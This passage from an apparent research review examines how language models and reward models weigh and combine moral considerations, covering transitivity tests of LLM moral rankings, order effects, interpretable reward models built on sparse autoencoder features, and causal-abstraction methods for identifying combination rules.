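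More recent experiments complicate any comparison with people. Johnson and Ahn, in *Principles of moral accounting*, ran nine studies on how people set good acts against bad ones. If someone litters and then picks up the same amount of litter, people blame her less than if she had only littered, but they still blame her somewhat, even though she has done no harm on balance. Picking up twice as much reduces the blame only a little more. Good acts also earn more praise if they come after the harm, and if they offset a similar kind of harm. Zhang and colleagues' two-act profiles could not reveal these last two effects, because they presented the acts in random order, without saying which came first, and always drew them from different foundations.

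The value of a good act can also depend on who performs it. Protzko and Schooler (2023), in *Moral contamination*, found that the more immoral a person had been in the past, the less credit people gave them for a good act now. They found no corresponding effect for bad acts by good people. If a model judged this way, a rating of the good act when performed by an anonymous person would be the wrong number to add.

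### Adding, averaging and the features within an act

Profiles of exactly two acts can't separate adding from averaging, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. The average of two numbers is half their sum, so both rules put the profiles in the same order. The rules can give different orders when the number of acts varies. For example, adding a small kindness to a heroic rescue raises the total but lowers the average. *The Arithmetic of Emotion* describes such an experiment with furniture, in which people preferred an excellent bed on its own to the same bed with a moderately good chest. In *Multiattribute judgment*, Birnbaum (2021) presented the price, risk and effectiveness of a vaccine alone, in pairs and all together. This design let him reject both addition and constant-weight averaging as explanations of people's intentions to get vaccinated.

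The rule in Zhang and colleagues' study also differs from Rules A and B, which combine harm, intent and consent within a single act. The study's rule combines the ratings of whole acts, and each rating already reflects how the model judged that act's features. A model could apply Rule B to every act and then add the ratings across a person's life, or apply Rule A and let the most extreme act dominate. The 160 profiles would reveal only how the model combines the ratings, not how it arrived at each one.

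Studies of people suggest that features within a single act also interact. Forsyth (1985), in *Individual Differences in Information Integration During Moral Judgment*, varied whether a person followed a moral norm and how good or bad the consequences were. For two groups of participants, divided by how idealistic and how relativistic they were, following the norm counted for less when the consequences were extremely bad. *Cooperative behavior in the workplace* reports that good intentions and good consequences improved people's judgment of a good deed but appeared to make no difference to a bad one, so the effect of a bad deed resembles a veto more than a term in a weighted sum.

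All the models' choices come from one question, "Which person is morally better?", asked in English. A model might combine the same acts differently if someone asked it how much blame a person deserves or whether to trust them. Using Elo ratings also assumes that a model has a stable ordering, which needs a separate test.

A rule could predict every choice without showing how the model makes it. The extremity premium could arise because early layers represent a rescue from a burning vehicle with an unusually large value, which later layers add to the rest. Later layers could instead give more weight to whichever act is more extreme. Or the model could first classify the person as a hero and then give less weight to the drinks at work. All three processes could produce the same 160 ratings. Examining or changing hidden states might distinguish them, but Zhang and colleagues did neither.

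## Testing whether a model has a stable ranking of moral values

Ratings like those of Zhang and colleagues always put acts in an order, even if the choices behind them don't fit one. So before looking for a model's combination rule, one can check whether its choices are consistent enough to come from a fixed ranking. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this on five models in *Do large language models rank moral values?* They found a good deal of order in the choices, but much of that order changed when they swapped the two options in a question.

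### Why a cycle rules out a ranking

Wasson and colleagues describe a military system that must choose one of three targets. Attacking A would force civilians to watch soldiers die, B would damage an ally's tanks, and C would destroy a religious site. Suppose a model judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. If u is a target's wrongness score, these judgments require u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), so A's score would have to be greater than itself. The model might give a sensible reason for each judgment, but it can't be picking the target with the lowest score.

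A cycle like this violates transitivity, which requires that if x is at least as wrong as y, and y is at least as wrong as z, then x is at least as wrong as z. If a judge's comparisons are transitive and cover every pair, there are scores u such that x is at least as wrong as y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y). The test makes no assumption about how the judge reaches its answers, so it works without access to a model's internals.

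### Three tests for choices that vary

A language model assigns a probability to each possible answer, so researchers need a standard for how much variation a ranking allows. Wasson and colleagues used three:

- The weak utility model requires a single ranking such that, in every pair, the judge picks the higher-ranked act as worse with a probability of at least 0.5.
- The high certainty model requires the same with a probability of at least 0.9.
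- The general random utility model allows several rankings. The judge draws one of them each time, so the probability of picking x over y is the total probability of the rankings that put x above y.

These are a weak test, a strict test and a mixture test. A judge that passes the strict test also passes the weak one, but a judge can pass either the weak test or the mixture test and fail the other. For example, a judge that draws equally often from the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB picks A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each, so it passes the mixture test and fails the weak one. A judge that always picks A over B and B over C, but splits evenly between A and C, passes the weak test and fails the mixture test, because any ranking with A above B and B above C also has A above C.

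### Seven scenes at a time

The scenes came from the Moral Foundations Vignettes, which Yu and colleagues also used. Wasson and colleagues distinguished seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. They used human ratings of severity to form six groups of scenes, from most to least severe, each with one scene per principle. The most severe group includes a boy setting traps to kill stray cats and a professor giving a student a bad grade out of dislike.

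Seven scenes make 21 pairs. For each pair, a model saw the scenes labelled 1 and 2 and had to answer with the number of the morally worse one. The researchers recorded the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the first token of the answer, then swapped the scenes and asked again. Six groups, each in two presentations, gave 12 sets of 21 probabilities for each model.

| Model | Weak test | Strict test | Mixture test |
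|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All | 36 of 60 | 8 | 13 |

Passing 36 of 60 sets is far better than chance. There are 2,097,152 ways to decide 21 pairs, and only 5,040 of them (0.24 per cent) fit a ranking, so a model that chose at random would almost never pass the weak test. Most failures were also small, as the paper lists only one cycle among the 35 possible groups of three scenes in 15 of the 24 sets that failed. But apart from GPT-5.2, the models hardly ever followed a ranking decisively.

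The low score on the mixture test is less informative than it looks, because the test makes no allowance for error. If the probabilities of picking A over B, B over C and A over C are p, q and r, then p + q − r must lie between 0 and 1 to pass. A judge with probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.95 gets 1.03 and fails, although it follows one ranking almost perfectly. At least three of the 60 sets passed the strict test and failed the mixture test.

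### Swapping the two scenes

The order of presentation is morally irrelevant, so swapping it shouldn't change the ranking. Wasson and colleagues found that swapping the order changed the ranking or the cycles in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and group. This count includes changes as small as two neighbouring scenes trading places. Two of the four unchanged combinations produced the same cycle in both orders.

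In 14 of the 30 combinations, the model had a ranking in both presentations, and the rankings listed in the paper show how much they changed. In two of these combinations, both from GPT-5.2, the two rankings were identical. In seven others, from GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek, they disagreed about only one to three of the 21 choices. In the remaining five, from Llama, Gemini and Grok, they disagreed about 17 to 20, which is close to a complete reversal. If a swap reverses a choice, the model has favoured the same number both times, although the number now refers to the other scene.

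Grok's answers for the first group are the clearest example. Originally, Grok ranked a man who stops his wife from leaving home worst and a US ambassador who jokes about the stupidity of Americans least bad. After the swap, it ranked the ambassador worst and the husband least bad. This swapped set was the only one of Grok's 12 sets to pass the strict test. A decisive, perfectly transitive ranking can therefore come from something other than the moral content of the scenes. If a researcher always numbers the scenes in the order of a fixed list, even a model that answers "1" every time passes all three tests.

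Changing the labels can have a similar effect. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models' moral choices were highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier findings about the models' moral preferences could not be upheld. People's moral judgments also shift with order and wording, and Wasson and colleagues leave open whether the effect is larger in models.

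### How averaging produces a ranking

Researchers often average moral choices over questions and presentations. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 probabilities for every pair of principles, every model except Llama passed both the weak test and the mixture test. The four rankings were nearly the same, with violations of physical care ranked worst and violations of loyalty least bad. Most people in an earlier study had put the same two principles first and last. Gemini's average passed the mixture test even though all 12 of its separate sets had failed it.

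An example with three acts shows how averaging can create a ranking:

| | A over B | B over C | A over C | Majority choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | cycle: A over B, B over C, C over A |
| Second set | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | cycle: B over A, A over C, C over B |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.6 | 0.65 | ranking: A, B, C |

The cycles run in opposite directions, so averaging cancels both. The two sets also fail the mixture test, with p + q − r at 1.3 and −0.1, while their average passes at 0.6. Averaging can also turn two rankings into a cycle. But if every set passes the mixture test, the average does too, because a mixture of mixtures of rankings is still a mixture of rankings.

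The paper calls the result an "aggregation artifact" and says that the averaged rankings of GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok match none of their individual sets. This is true of DeepSeek and Grok, and also of Gemini, but the paper's own list of rankings shows that GPT-5.2 gave exactly its averaged ranking in both presentations of the fourth group.

Averaging over the two orders is a standard way to remove the effect of position. Suppose a model picks A as worse than B with a probability of 0.95 in one order and 0.15 in the other. The average of 0.55 may reflect a real but slight tendency to judge A worse. An averaged ranking can describe such tendencies, but it doesn't show that the model applies the ranking when it answers a question. None of the averages passed the strict test.

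Even if the models do tend to rank physical care first, they may be responding to how severe the scenes are, or to harm to animals, rather than to the principle. People rated the physical-care scene as more severe than the loyalty scene in every group, and five of the six physical-care scenes involve cruelty to animals.

### Rules that don't produce a stable ranking

A model that follows a fixed rule can still rank the principles differently from one group to the next, because the scenes differ. Suppose a model always picks the scene that people rated as worse. Fairness then comes first in the first group, where a professor grades a student unfairly, and fourth in the fifth group, where a footballer fakes a foul. A researcher who looked only at the ranking of principles might call the model unstable, even though its rule hasn't changed. If holism about reasons is right, we should expect still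 more variation, because the same consideration can count differently in different cases. Wasson and colleagues accept that differences between groups may be reasonable, and mainly criticize the changes that follow a swap.

A cycle within one set is stronger evidence, because the seven scenes stay the same. It excludes a ranking by wrongness, but it doesn't exclude a fixed rule. For example, a model could compare two acts on harm, malice and betrayal, and pick whichever is worse on at least two of the three:

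| Act | Harm | Malice | Betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 |

A model might judge one act worse than another if it is worse on at least two of harm, malice and betrayal. Say B is worse than A on malice and betrayal, C is worse than B on harm and betrayal, and A is worse than C on harm and malice. Applying this same rule every time produces a cycle. The rule fits Dietrich and List's format, which doesn't require the weighing relation to be transitive. Wasson and colleagues hold that if choices don't fit a ranking, "no attribution of moral weighing is warranted". That is true of weighing by a single score of wrongness, but not of every way of comparing acts.

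One cycle in the study might come from a stable rule. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek both had a cycle, in both presentations, among three scenes: a staff member interrupts the mayor's speech, a boy tells a woman she looks like her overweight bulldog, and a former general says he would never buy an American product. Position alone is therefore unlikely to explain the cycle, although three close decisions could also have produced it.

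The results are also limited to immediate answers. Wasson and colleagues needed the probabilities of the first token, so they switched off reasoning in every model and left out Anthropic's Claude models, which don't provide these probabilities. Models that write out an argument before answering sometimes reach different conclusions, and the researchers leave open whether reasoning would make the choices more transitive.

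### Moral performance and moral competence

Wasson and colleagues connect their test to a distinction that Haas and colleagues drew in *Nature* in 2026. Moral performance is producing morally appropriate answers, while moral competence is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. The philosopher Joshua May, a co-author of the *Nature* paper, described its proposals in an interview with the university news site UAB Reporter (2026). Because models may have seen the standard dilemmas and commentary on them during training, Haas and colleagues propose unfamiliar cases, such as one about artificial insemination in which a father becomes his own half-brother.

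They also recommend varying both details that matter morally and details that don't. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if the lie protects a surprise party, whereas the day of the week makes no difference. A competent model's judgment should change with the first detail but not the second. Swapping two scenes tests the second kind of detail, and most of the models failed that test. Passing every such test would show only which features a model uses, not how it combines them.

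Models may also need help to find the relevant features. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with people in two experiments. According to *Language Model Moral Competence*, MINT Lab's literature review, GPT-4o outperformed non-experts on four of five dimensions of moral competence when the researchers used published vignettes. Several models did significantly worse than people on new scenarios that mixed the relevant features with irrelevant details. The review suggests that standard vignettes make the task much easier by picking out what matters in advance. The one-sentence scenes in the transitivity study also do this, so that study tests comparison more than the ability to recognize relevant features.

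A single stable ranking may also be the wrong goal for some systems. Wasson and colleagues report that Haas and colleagues think a model with many users should accommodate several sets of moral commitments. The mixture test could measure whether a model does this consistently, while the strict test suits a system that has to follow one protocol.

### Principles in a network of 57 units

The philosopher Marcello Guarini looked for moral principles inside a much smaller network in 2013. Its inputs described cases in which Jack or Jill kills the other or lets the other die, with various motives and consequences. He trained it on 59 cases labelled permissible or impermissible and tested it on 267 more. Jonathan Dancy had suggested that neural networks might show how people can learn right from wrong without principles. The earlier *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* had used similar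 networks to question that suggestion.

For each case, Guarini recorded the activity of the network's 24 hidden units, then found the directions along which this activity varied most across cases. The main direction separated permissible cases from impermissible ones. Killing and revenge generally moved a case towards the impermissible side, while self-defence and the relief of extreme suffering moved it towards the permissible side. Guarini concluded that the network had implicit "contributory standards", in which a feature always counts towards the same verdict but by an amount that can vary. Such a standard is weaker than an exceptionless principle, which would let one deduce the verdict from the facts.

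Guarini's network classified letting someone die to escape an imposed burden as permissible, but killing for the same reason as impermissible. Yet the hidden-layer activity for one such killing was closer to that of the permissible cases, on a distance measure that accounts for each group's spread. Guarini inferred that freedom from the burden outweighs killing in the hidden layer, but that the order reverses at the output. If he is right, even a network with consistent verdicts can weigh the same two features differently at different stages.

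But the hidden layer has to represent freedom from a burden because that feature helps make letting die permissible. A killing that shares the feature could therefore resemble the permissible cases even if the feature has no effect on its verdict. The network judged all 37 cases of killing to escape a burden impermissible, which would also happen if killing cancelled freedom from the burden. When Guarini tested the two features separately, the network judged killing alone impermissible. It judged escaping the burden permissible when he replaced the action with an input it had never seen. These tests support his claim about the direction in which each feature counts, but they don't show whether killing outweighs freedom from the burden or cancels it when both are present.

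## Systems built so that the combination rule can be read

Guarini trained his network first and worked out its moral standards afterwards. Other researchers design a system so that its last step, from features to output, is a readable formula. One such design is a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of SAE features. Another uses a language model only to find the features, and a separate model with a stated rule then produces the verdict.

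### How SARM scores an answer

A reward model is a network that scores another model's answers during training. Developers collect pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one. They take a language model, replace the part that outputs words with one that outputs a single number, and train it to give the better answer the higher number. The training uses the Elo formula, on a different scale, to turn the gap between two scores into the probability that people prefer the first answer. The other model then learns to produce answers with high scores, so it also learns anything the reward model scores highly by mistake, such as length.

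An ordinary reward model already ends in a weighted sum, since it multiplies each number in the last hidden state by a weight and adds the results. Since those numbers rarely have a clear meaning, neither do the weights. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, replace these numbers with SAE features. They build their model, SARM, in three steps:

1. They train an SAE on hidden states from the middle layer of a Llama-3 model. They use only the last token of each sentence, so that the features reflect whole sentences and not single words. In the larger version the SAE has 65,536 features, and it sets all but the 192 most active to zero.
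2. They discard the layers above the SAE and give each feature a weight.
3. They train the model on about 80,000 preference pairs. This training adjusts the weights and the layers below the SAE, but leaves the SAE itself unchanged.

If zᵢ is the activity of feature i and wᵢ its weight, the score is

r = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + zₘwₘ.

GPT-4o described the features from texts that activate them. Four examples show what the weights look like:

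| Feature | Label | Weight (× 10⁻⁴) |
|---|---|---|
| 58353 | Calculations and programming | +8.01 |
| 60427 | Ethical considerations | +7.06 |
| 13950 | Derogatory and offensive | −8.28 |
| 17289 | Harmful actions and advice | −8.77 |

Suppose an answer has an activity of 3 on "ethical considerations" and 2 on "harmful actions and advice". Together they contribute 3 × 7.06 − 2 × 8.77 = 3.64, in the table's units. Ethical language can therefore offset harmful advice at a fixed rate, and no single feature determines the result regardless of the others. The limit of 192 active features allows one kind of interaction, because a feature that becomes active can push another out of the sum.

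### Accuracy and the test of a changed weight

SARM's readable last step did not make its overall score worse than those of comparison models. On RewardBench 2, a test of how well reward models pick the better answer, SARM's larger version scored 73.6. GPT-4.1 scored 72.3, and Skywork-Llama-8B, an ordinary reward model with nearly twice as many parameters as SARM, scored 71.8. Most of SARM's lead over Skywork comes from one of the six categories, which covers questions with several correct answers. Without that category, the lead shrinks from 1.8 points to 0.7. SARM also scored lower than Skywork on safety, 91.3 to 94.2. The SAE's features do help, since the overall score fell to 68.4 when Zhang, Shi and colleagues replaced the trained SAE with a random layer of the same size.

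They also tested whether changing a weight changes the score in the intended way. Using pairs of safe and unsafe answers, they picked the feature whose activity differed most between the preferred and rejected answers, then multiplied its weight by a constant. Scores on safety-related texts rose clearly, while scores on unrelated texts hardly changed.

Part of this result follows from the formula. If the weight changes from w to cw, each score changes by (c − 1)wz, where z is the feature's activation, so answers in which the feature is inactive keep their score. The experiment also shows that this feature is often active in texts about safety and seldom elsewhere, but a feature that detects the phrasing of a polite refusal would show the same pattern. The test therefore shows that someone can adjust the rule, but not what the feature represents.

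### A readable weight on an unreadable input

A sum of features can express almost any rule if the features already combine other properties. Suppose SARM had a feature that was 1 when an act does harm without consent and 0 otherwise, and gave it a weight of −1. The score would be −1 in exactly the cases where Rule B returns "wrong". Consent would cancel harm in the layers below, and the last step would be a weighted sum with a single term. GPT-4o would be given texts about people being injured against their will and might well label the feature "harm". Anyone who read the weights would then wrongly conclude that harm always lowers the score and that consent makes no difference. Dietrich and List's redescription of properties hides interactions in the same way.

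SARM's own results suggest that much of its performance depends on the layers below the sum. In the smaller version, Zhang, Shi and colleagues moved the SAE to different layers. The model scored 36.2 on RewardBench 2 with the SAE at layer 7, 53.6 at layer 10 and 62.5 at layer 14. Moving it above layer 14 changed the score little. A weighted sum of early features is therefore not enough to reach the higher scores. But the additional layers may help by processing the text in general, so the rise doesn't show that they combine moral considerations in particular.

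In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) examined a related gap in two ordinary reward models. The score of such a model is exactly the sum of what its components add to the last hidden state, so one can rank the components by their contribution. Nadaf also ranked them by activation patching from the rejected answer to the preferred one. The average correlation between the two rankings was −0.26 in one model and −0.03 in the other, so contributions were not a good guide to what the score depends on in these models.

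In one comparison of two answers for helpfulness, the last layer made the biggest contribution, but patching the first layer had the biggest effect because every later layer builds on it. Nadaf used only three pairs of answers per model, so the exact correlations mean little. Even so, a sum can be exact without showing how the network computed its terms.

### Labels as interpretations

The feature names are another source of error. The example texts for SARM's "ethical considerations" feature include a routine closing line that invites further questions. Those for "derogatory and offensive" include a mild joke about an American, a Briton and a German in a bar. One sentence about reusable code appears under both "calculations and programming" and "general advice". Zhang, Shi and colleagues acknowledge that some features may have unclear meanings, because nothing in SAE training makes features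 match human concepts.

*Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (Nagilla, 2026) shows that a plausible feature label can mislead. Some SAE features in a Llama model mostly tracked whether a solution was complete, although they seemed to track the quality of reasoning because they separated good solutions from bad ones. Of the good solutions, 99 per cent ended with a boxed answer, compared with 69 per cent of the bad ones, and three surface cues, including the box, separated the two groups fairly well on their own. A similar explanation is possible for SARM's "calculations and programming" feature, because two of the three texts that illustrate it also end with a boxed answer.

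Training can also change what a feature responds to, because it alters the layers that feed the SAE. *SteerRM* (2026) found that SAEs trained on a language model's hidden states worked about as well on a reward model built from it, and that replacing the hidden states with the SAE's reconstructions of them hardly changed the scores. This is some evidence that the change may be small, but unlike SARM, those reward models were not trained with the SAE in place.

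Some designers avoid the naming problem by choosing the concepts in advance. The reward model in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) learns attributes such as helpfulness and correctness from labelled examples. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) extends the idea to a complete language model. The model splits its hidden state into known concepts, unknown concepts and a remainder, then adds their contributions to score each possible next token. Both designs make the last step easier to interpret, but a transformer still computes how strongly each concept is present.

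### Feature identity and feature integration

Those designs assume that a sum of features captures what matters in a hidden state. In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) argues that the sum captures only part of it. On this view, a network uses the same numbers to store which concepts are present (feature identity) and how they combine (feature integration). For example, "surprise" produces joy when combined with "birthday" and anxiety when combined with "diagnosis". Claflin proposes that SAEs capture feature identity but miss much of feature integration.

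To test this, Claflin trained an SAE with 50,000 features on the middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, a small language model. A second network then used the SAE's features to predict what the SAE had failed to reconstruct. One part of this network computed a new weighted sum of the features, and the other multiplied them together. When Claflin trained the SAE and the second network jointly, the reconstruction error was 41.3 per cent lower than with the SAE alone.

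Most of that improvement is not evidence of interactions. Adding one weighted sum of features to another gives a third weighted sum, so the additive part can't show that sums miss anything. Claflin also measured how much the language model's predictions changed when the reconstruction replaced the original hidden state:

| Added to the SAE | Reduction in prediction error |
|---|---|
| Additive part | 50.9 per cent |
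| Multiplying part | 8.6 per cent |
| Both | 51.9 per cent |

The multiplying part helps on its own, but it adds only one percentage point when the additive part is already included. Claflin acknowledges the overlap and says that most feature computation may be simple.

Intervening on a feature gives more direct evidence of an interaction. Claflin used texts that were formal or informal and emotional or neutral, and trained another SAE on the multiplying part to find integration features. One of its 7,500 features varied especially strongly across the four kinds of text. Claflin set this feature's activity to different levels and recorded the model's scores for four groups of words, represented by "therefore", "devastated", "basically" and "literally". The effect on emotional words depended on whether they were formal or casual (F = 5.06, p = 0.027). Changing the additive part produced no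 such interaction, nor did changing a second integration feature chosen for comparison.

This evidence is modest because it rests on one feature and a p-value not far below 0.05, and it concerns style rather than morality. The feature was also hard to interpret. The texts that activated integration features most strongly tended to end in words like "that" or in a closing bracket, which doesn't show what the features combine.

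Claflin's criticism also affects SARM less directly than it may seem. SARM's score is computed only from its features, so the sum accounts for the whole score, even if it leaves out information in the hidden state. Claflin's more relevant point is that some apparent features may be mixtures of identity and integration. If so, some of SARM's 65,536 weights belong to combinations that look like single concepts.

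### A stated rule outside the language model

An older design keeps the rule outside the language model. Kwon, Levine and Tenenbaum presented it at a workshop in 2023 and described it more fully in *Neuro-Symbolic Models of Human Moral Judgment* (2024). They used GPT-4 to estimate a scenario's morally relevant features, then passed the estimates to a separate model that predicts people's judgments.

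One set of scenarios concerns Hank, whom a stranger offers money to damage a neighbour's property without permission. The separate model comes from earlier psychological research and predicts the share of people who find the act acceptable as

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(offer − β · cost))),

where "cost" is the price of repairing the damage. With β = 2 and an offer of $1,000, for example, the model predicts that a majority will accept damage that costs $400 to repair, since 1,000 − 800 is positive, and reject damage that costs $600. β is therefore the rate at which damage counts against money, and γ sets how sharply opinion changes around that point. Few of the rules in this field are so easy to read.

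Kwon and colleagues tested the approach on 148 scenarios about breaking rules, which also included jumping a queue and diving noisily into a pool. They compared several ways of choosing and combining the features:

| Method | Accuracy | Average error in the predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 84.3 per cent | 0.29 |
| GPT-4 chooses and estimates the features, regression combines them | 83.3 | 0.10 |
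| Psychologists choose the features, GPT-4 estimates them, regression combines them | 84.1 | 0.10 |
| The same features and estimates, existing psychological models combine them | 84.1 | 0.11 |
| The same, but with people's estimates | 88.1 | 0.08 |

The workshop abstract reports a gain of 18 points in accuracy, but that was over a method that used an older language model. Compared with GPT-4 alone, the separate rule left accuracy about the same and made the predicted shares much closer to people's. (For the pool, no psychological model existed, so the researchers used regression there too.)

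The stated rule describes the separate model and, as far as the predictions fit, the people whose judgments it predicts. It does not describe GPT-4, whose own judgments did not follow the rule in a further experiment about a fishing community. In these scenarios, one person using a powerful new hook does little harm, but the fish could die out if everyone interested used one. The separate model compares how well off people would be if nobody used the hook with how well off they would be if everyone interested did. Using GPT-4's estimates of these outcomes, the separate model got every case right, but GPT-4 got only half of them right when it judged the same cases directly. Kwon and colleagues describe GPT-4's direct judgments as completely unresponsive to the relevant features, although they had a correlation of 0.66 with the correct answers.

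GPT-4's estimates were also closer to the true outcomes than people's were. People expected losses when there were still too few fishers to collapse the stock, and the separate model predicted their judgments better from their own mistaken estimates. Even a good rule for human judgment can therefore need people's own perceptions of the features as inputs. Like a rule inferred from choices alone, such a rule may also predict people's judgments without describing the steps they take to reach them.

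In the workshop version, the researchers did test GPT-4 itself by changing the features it had called important and checking whether its verdicts changed. This can show which features GPT-4 uses, but not whether it follows the separate model's rule.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) leave a similar gap in *IR³*. They infer a reward function from a trained model's answers and then write it as a weighted sum of SAE features. They acknowledge that several reward functions can produce the same behaviour. The weights therefore describe the reward function they inferred, and the reward model that shaped the answers may have worked differently.

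Researchers still separate features from rules in this way. Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Morality is Contextual*, collected judgments from 101 people on 300 scenarios about killing, deception and lawbreaking. In one, a farmer shoots a stranger who approaches his barn at night. A language model identifies which features are present, such as an armed attacker, and a separate model with learned weights uses them to predict whether most people will blame the act, support it or stay neutral. This method matched the majority in about 60 per cent of cases, compared with about 30 per cent for language models that answered directly. The weights show which features make blame or support more likely in this group of people. The language models that supplied the features evidently judged the scenarios on some other basis.

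## Interventions that could identify a combination rule

SARM's last step is readable because its designers built it as a weighted sum. To find the rule in an ordinary language model, a researcher has to change features inside the network and record how the output changes. Changing one feature at a time shows which features the network uses. To learn how the network combines two features, the researcher has to change each one alone and also change both together.

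### Changing harm and consent in four runs

Suppose a researcher can set a network's internal representations of harm and consent. A crossed intervention takes four runs: one with no change, one that changes only harm, one that changes only consent, and one that changes both. If Y is the output of a run, the interaction is

Y(both) − Y(harm only) − Y(consent only) + Y(no change).

This is zero if changing harm has the same effect with and without consent.

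The feature values chosen for an intervention matter as much as the number of runs. As the twelve cases showed, raising harm from 1 to 2 with consent separates Rule A, the weighted sum, from Rule B, under which consent cancels harm. Raising harm from 0 to 1 can't separate them, because both rules change the verdict to "wrong" without consent and keep it "permissible" with consent.

The table shows the four runs for these higher levels of harm, with intent at 0. It also includes a score for Rule B, H(1 − C), which is at least 1 if and only if there is harm and no consent.

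| Harm | Consent | Rule A: score (wrong from 2) | Rule A: verdict | Rule B: score (wrong from 1) | Rule B: verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 2 | wrong | 1 | wrong |
| 2 | no | 4 | wrong | 2 | wrong |
| 1 | yes | 0 | permissible | 0 | permissible |
| 2 | yes | 2 | **wrong** | 0 | **permissible** |

### The scale can create or hide an interaction

If "wrong" counts as 1 and "permissible" as 0, the interaction in the verdicts is 1 − 1 − 0 + 1 = 1 for Rule A, the additive rule, and 0 − 1 − 0 + 1 = 0 for Rule B, the cancelling rule. Only the additive rule seems to have an interaction. In the scores, however, the interaction is 2 − 4 − 0 + 2 = 0 for Rule A and 0 − 2 − 0 + 1 = −1 for Rule B, so only the cancelling rule has one.

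The threshold causes this reversal. More harm always adds 2 to Rule A's score, but the verdict depends only on whether the score reaches the threshold. The extra harm therefore changes the verdict only when there is consent, because the score then starts below the threshold and the 2 points are enough to reach it. Without consent, the score has already reached the threshold.

Probabilities can mislead in a similar way. When a model has two possible answers, the log odds of "wrong" are its score for "wrong" minus its score for the other answer. Suppose these log odds equal Rule A's score minus 2. Raising harm from 0 to 1 adds 2 to the log odds with or without consent, but it raises the probability of "wrong" from 12 to 50 per cent without consent and only from 2 to 12 per cent with it. A researcher who recorded probabilities would conclude that consent weakens the effect of harm, while one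 who recorded log odds would find that harm and consent have independent effects.

No scale is right for every purpose, but some results hold on any scale that keeps the scores in the same order. In Rule B's score, raising harm from 1 to 2 has an effect without consent and no effect with it. Rescaling that preserves order can't remove this contrast, because it keeps equal scores equal and different scores different. It also can't remove a reversal, as in Dancy's example, where illegality counts against most acts but in favour of a protest. An effect that disappears or changes sign is therefore much better evidence of an interaction than one that only shrinks. The researcher still has to check that the output could have changed, because a probability close to 0 or 1 can hide a real effect.

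### Testing the steps of an algorithm

A crossed intervention shows how the output depends on two features, but not the steps the network takes to compute it. Causal abstraction tests a proposed algorithm for those steps by checking whether parts of the network play the roles of the algorithm's variables.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate it with a task that psychologists give to infants and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to decide whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. One possible algorithm compares the objects in each pair, then checks whether the two results agree. Its intermediate variables are "first pair matches" and "second pair matches".

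To test whether a network contains such a variable, researchers use an interchange intervention, which is activation patching with a prediction attached:

1. Choose a variable in the algorithm and a part of the network that might store it.
2. Run the network on one input, called the source, and record the activity of that part.
3. Run the network on another input, called the base, but replace the part's activity with the recorded activity.
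4. Make the same replacement in the algorithm, by giving the variable its value from the source and calculating the output for the base.
5. Compare the two outputs, and repeat for many pairs of inputs.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs in which the algorithm's output matches the model's. According to *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026), the algorithm abstracts the model if interventions on the algorithm's variables predict the outputs of the corresponding interventions on the model.

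For the moral rules, the base input could describe moderate harm with consent, and the source input could describe grave harm without consent. The researcher replaces only the part of the base's activations that stores harm, using the corresponding part from the source. Rule A then predicts "wrong" and Rule B predicts "permissible".

Networks seldom store a variable in its own set of neurons. In a network that had learned the task with two pairs, researchers could not find the algorithm's variables in any group of neurons, but Geiger and colleagues report that the variables appeared after the axes of a hidden layer were rotated. A function that re-expresses the network's activity in this way is called an alignment map. In distributed alignment search, researchers train the map until the interventions produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts. Training makes the search efficient, but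 it also favors maps that confirm the hypothesis.

According to Geiger and colleagues, a system implements an algorithm only relative to a class of permitted maps between the two. They describe a circuit that compares the first pair, then computes the final answer directly from all four objects, without comparing the second pair separately. The second pair matches exactly when the answer to "does the first pair match?" equals the final answer, so a map that combines these two values can recover the missing comparison. Under that map, the circuit implements the three-step algorithm. But setting one of the algorithm's variables then requires replacing some of the circuit's connections, not just changing a value.

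### Many explanations of one small network

More than one algorithm can pass the test even without elaborate maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained one with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which returns 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and looked for explanations in two ways.

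The researchers started with two candidate algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that could store their intermediate variables. Both algorithms fit with perfect interchange accuracy, and the search found 159 ways to place them in the network. The researchers also started from the network and searched for circuits that still compute XOR when everything else is removed. They found 85 circuits, with an average of about 536 consistent readings of each circuit's neurons as logic gates, for a total of 45,543 readings.

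As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements for algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates.

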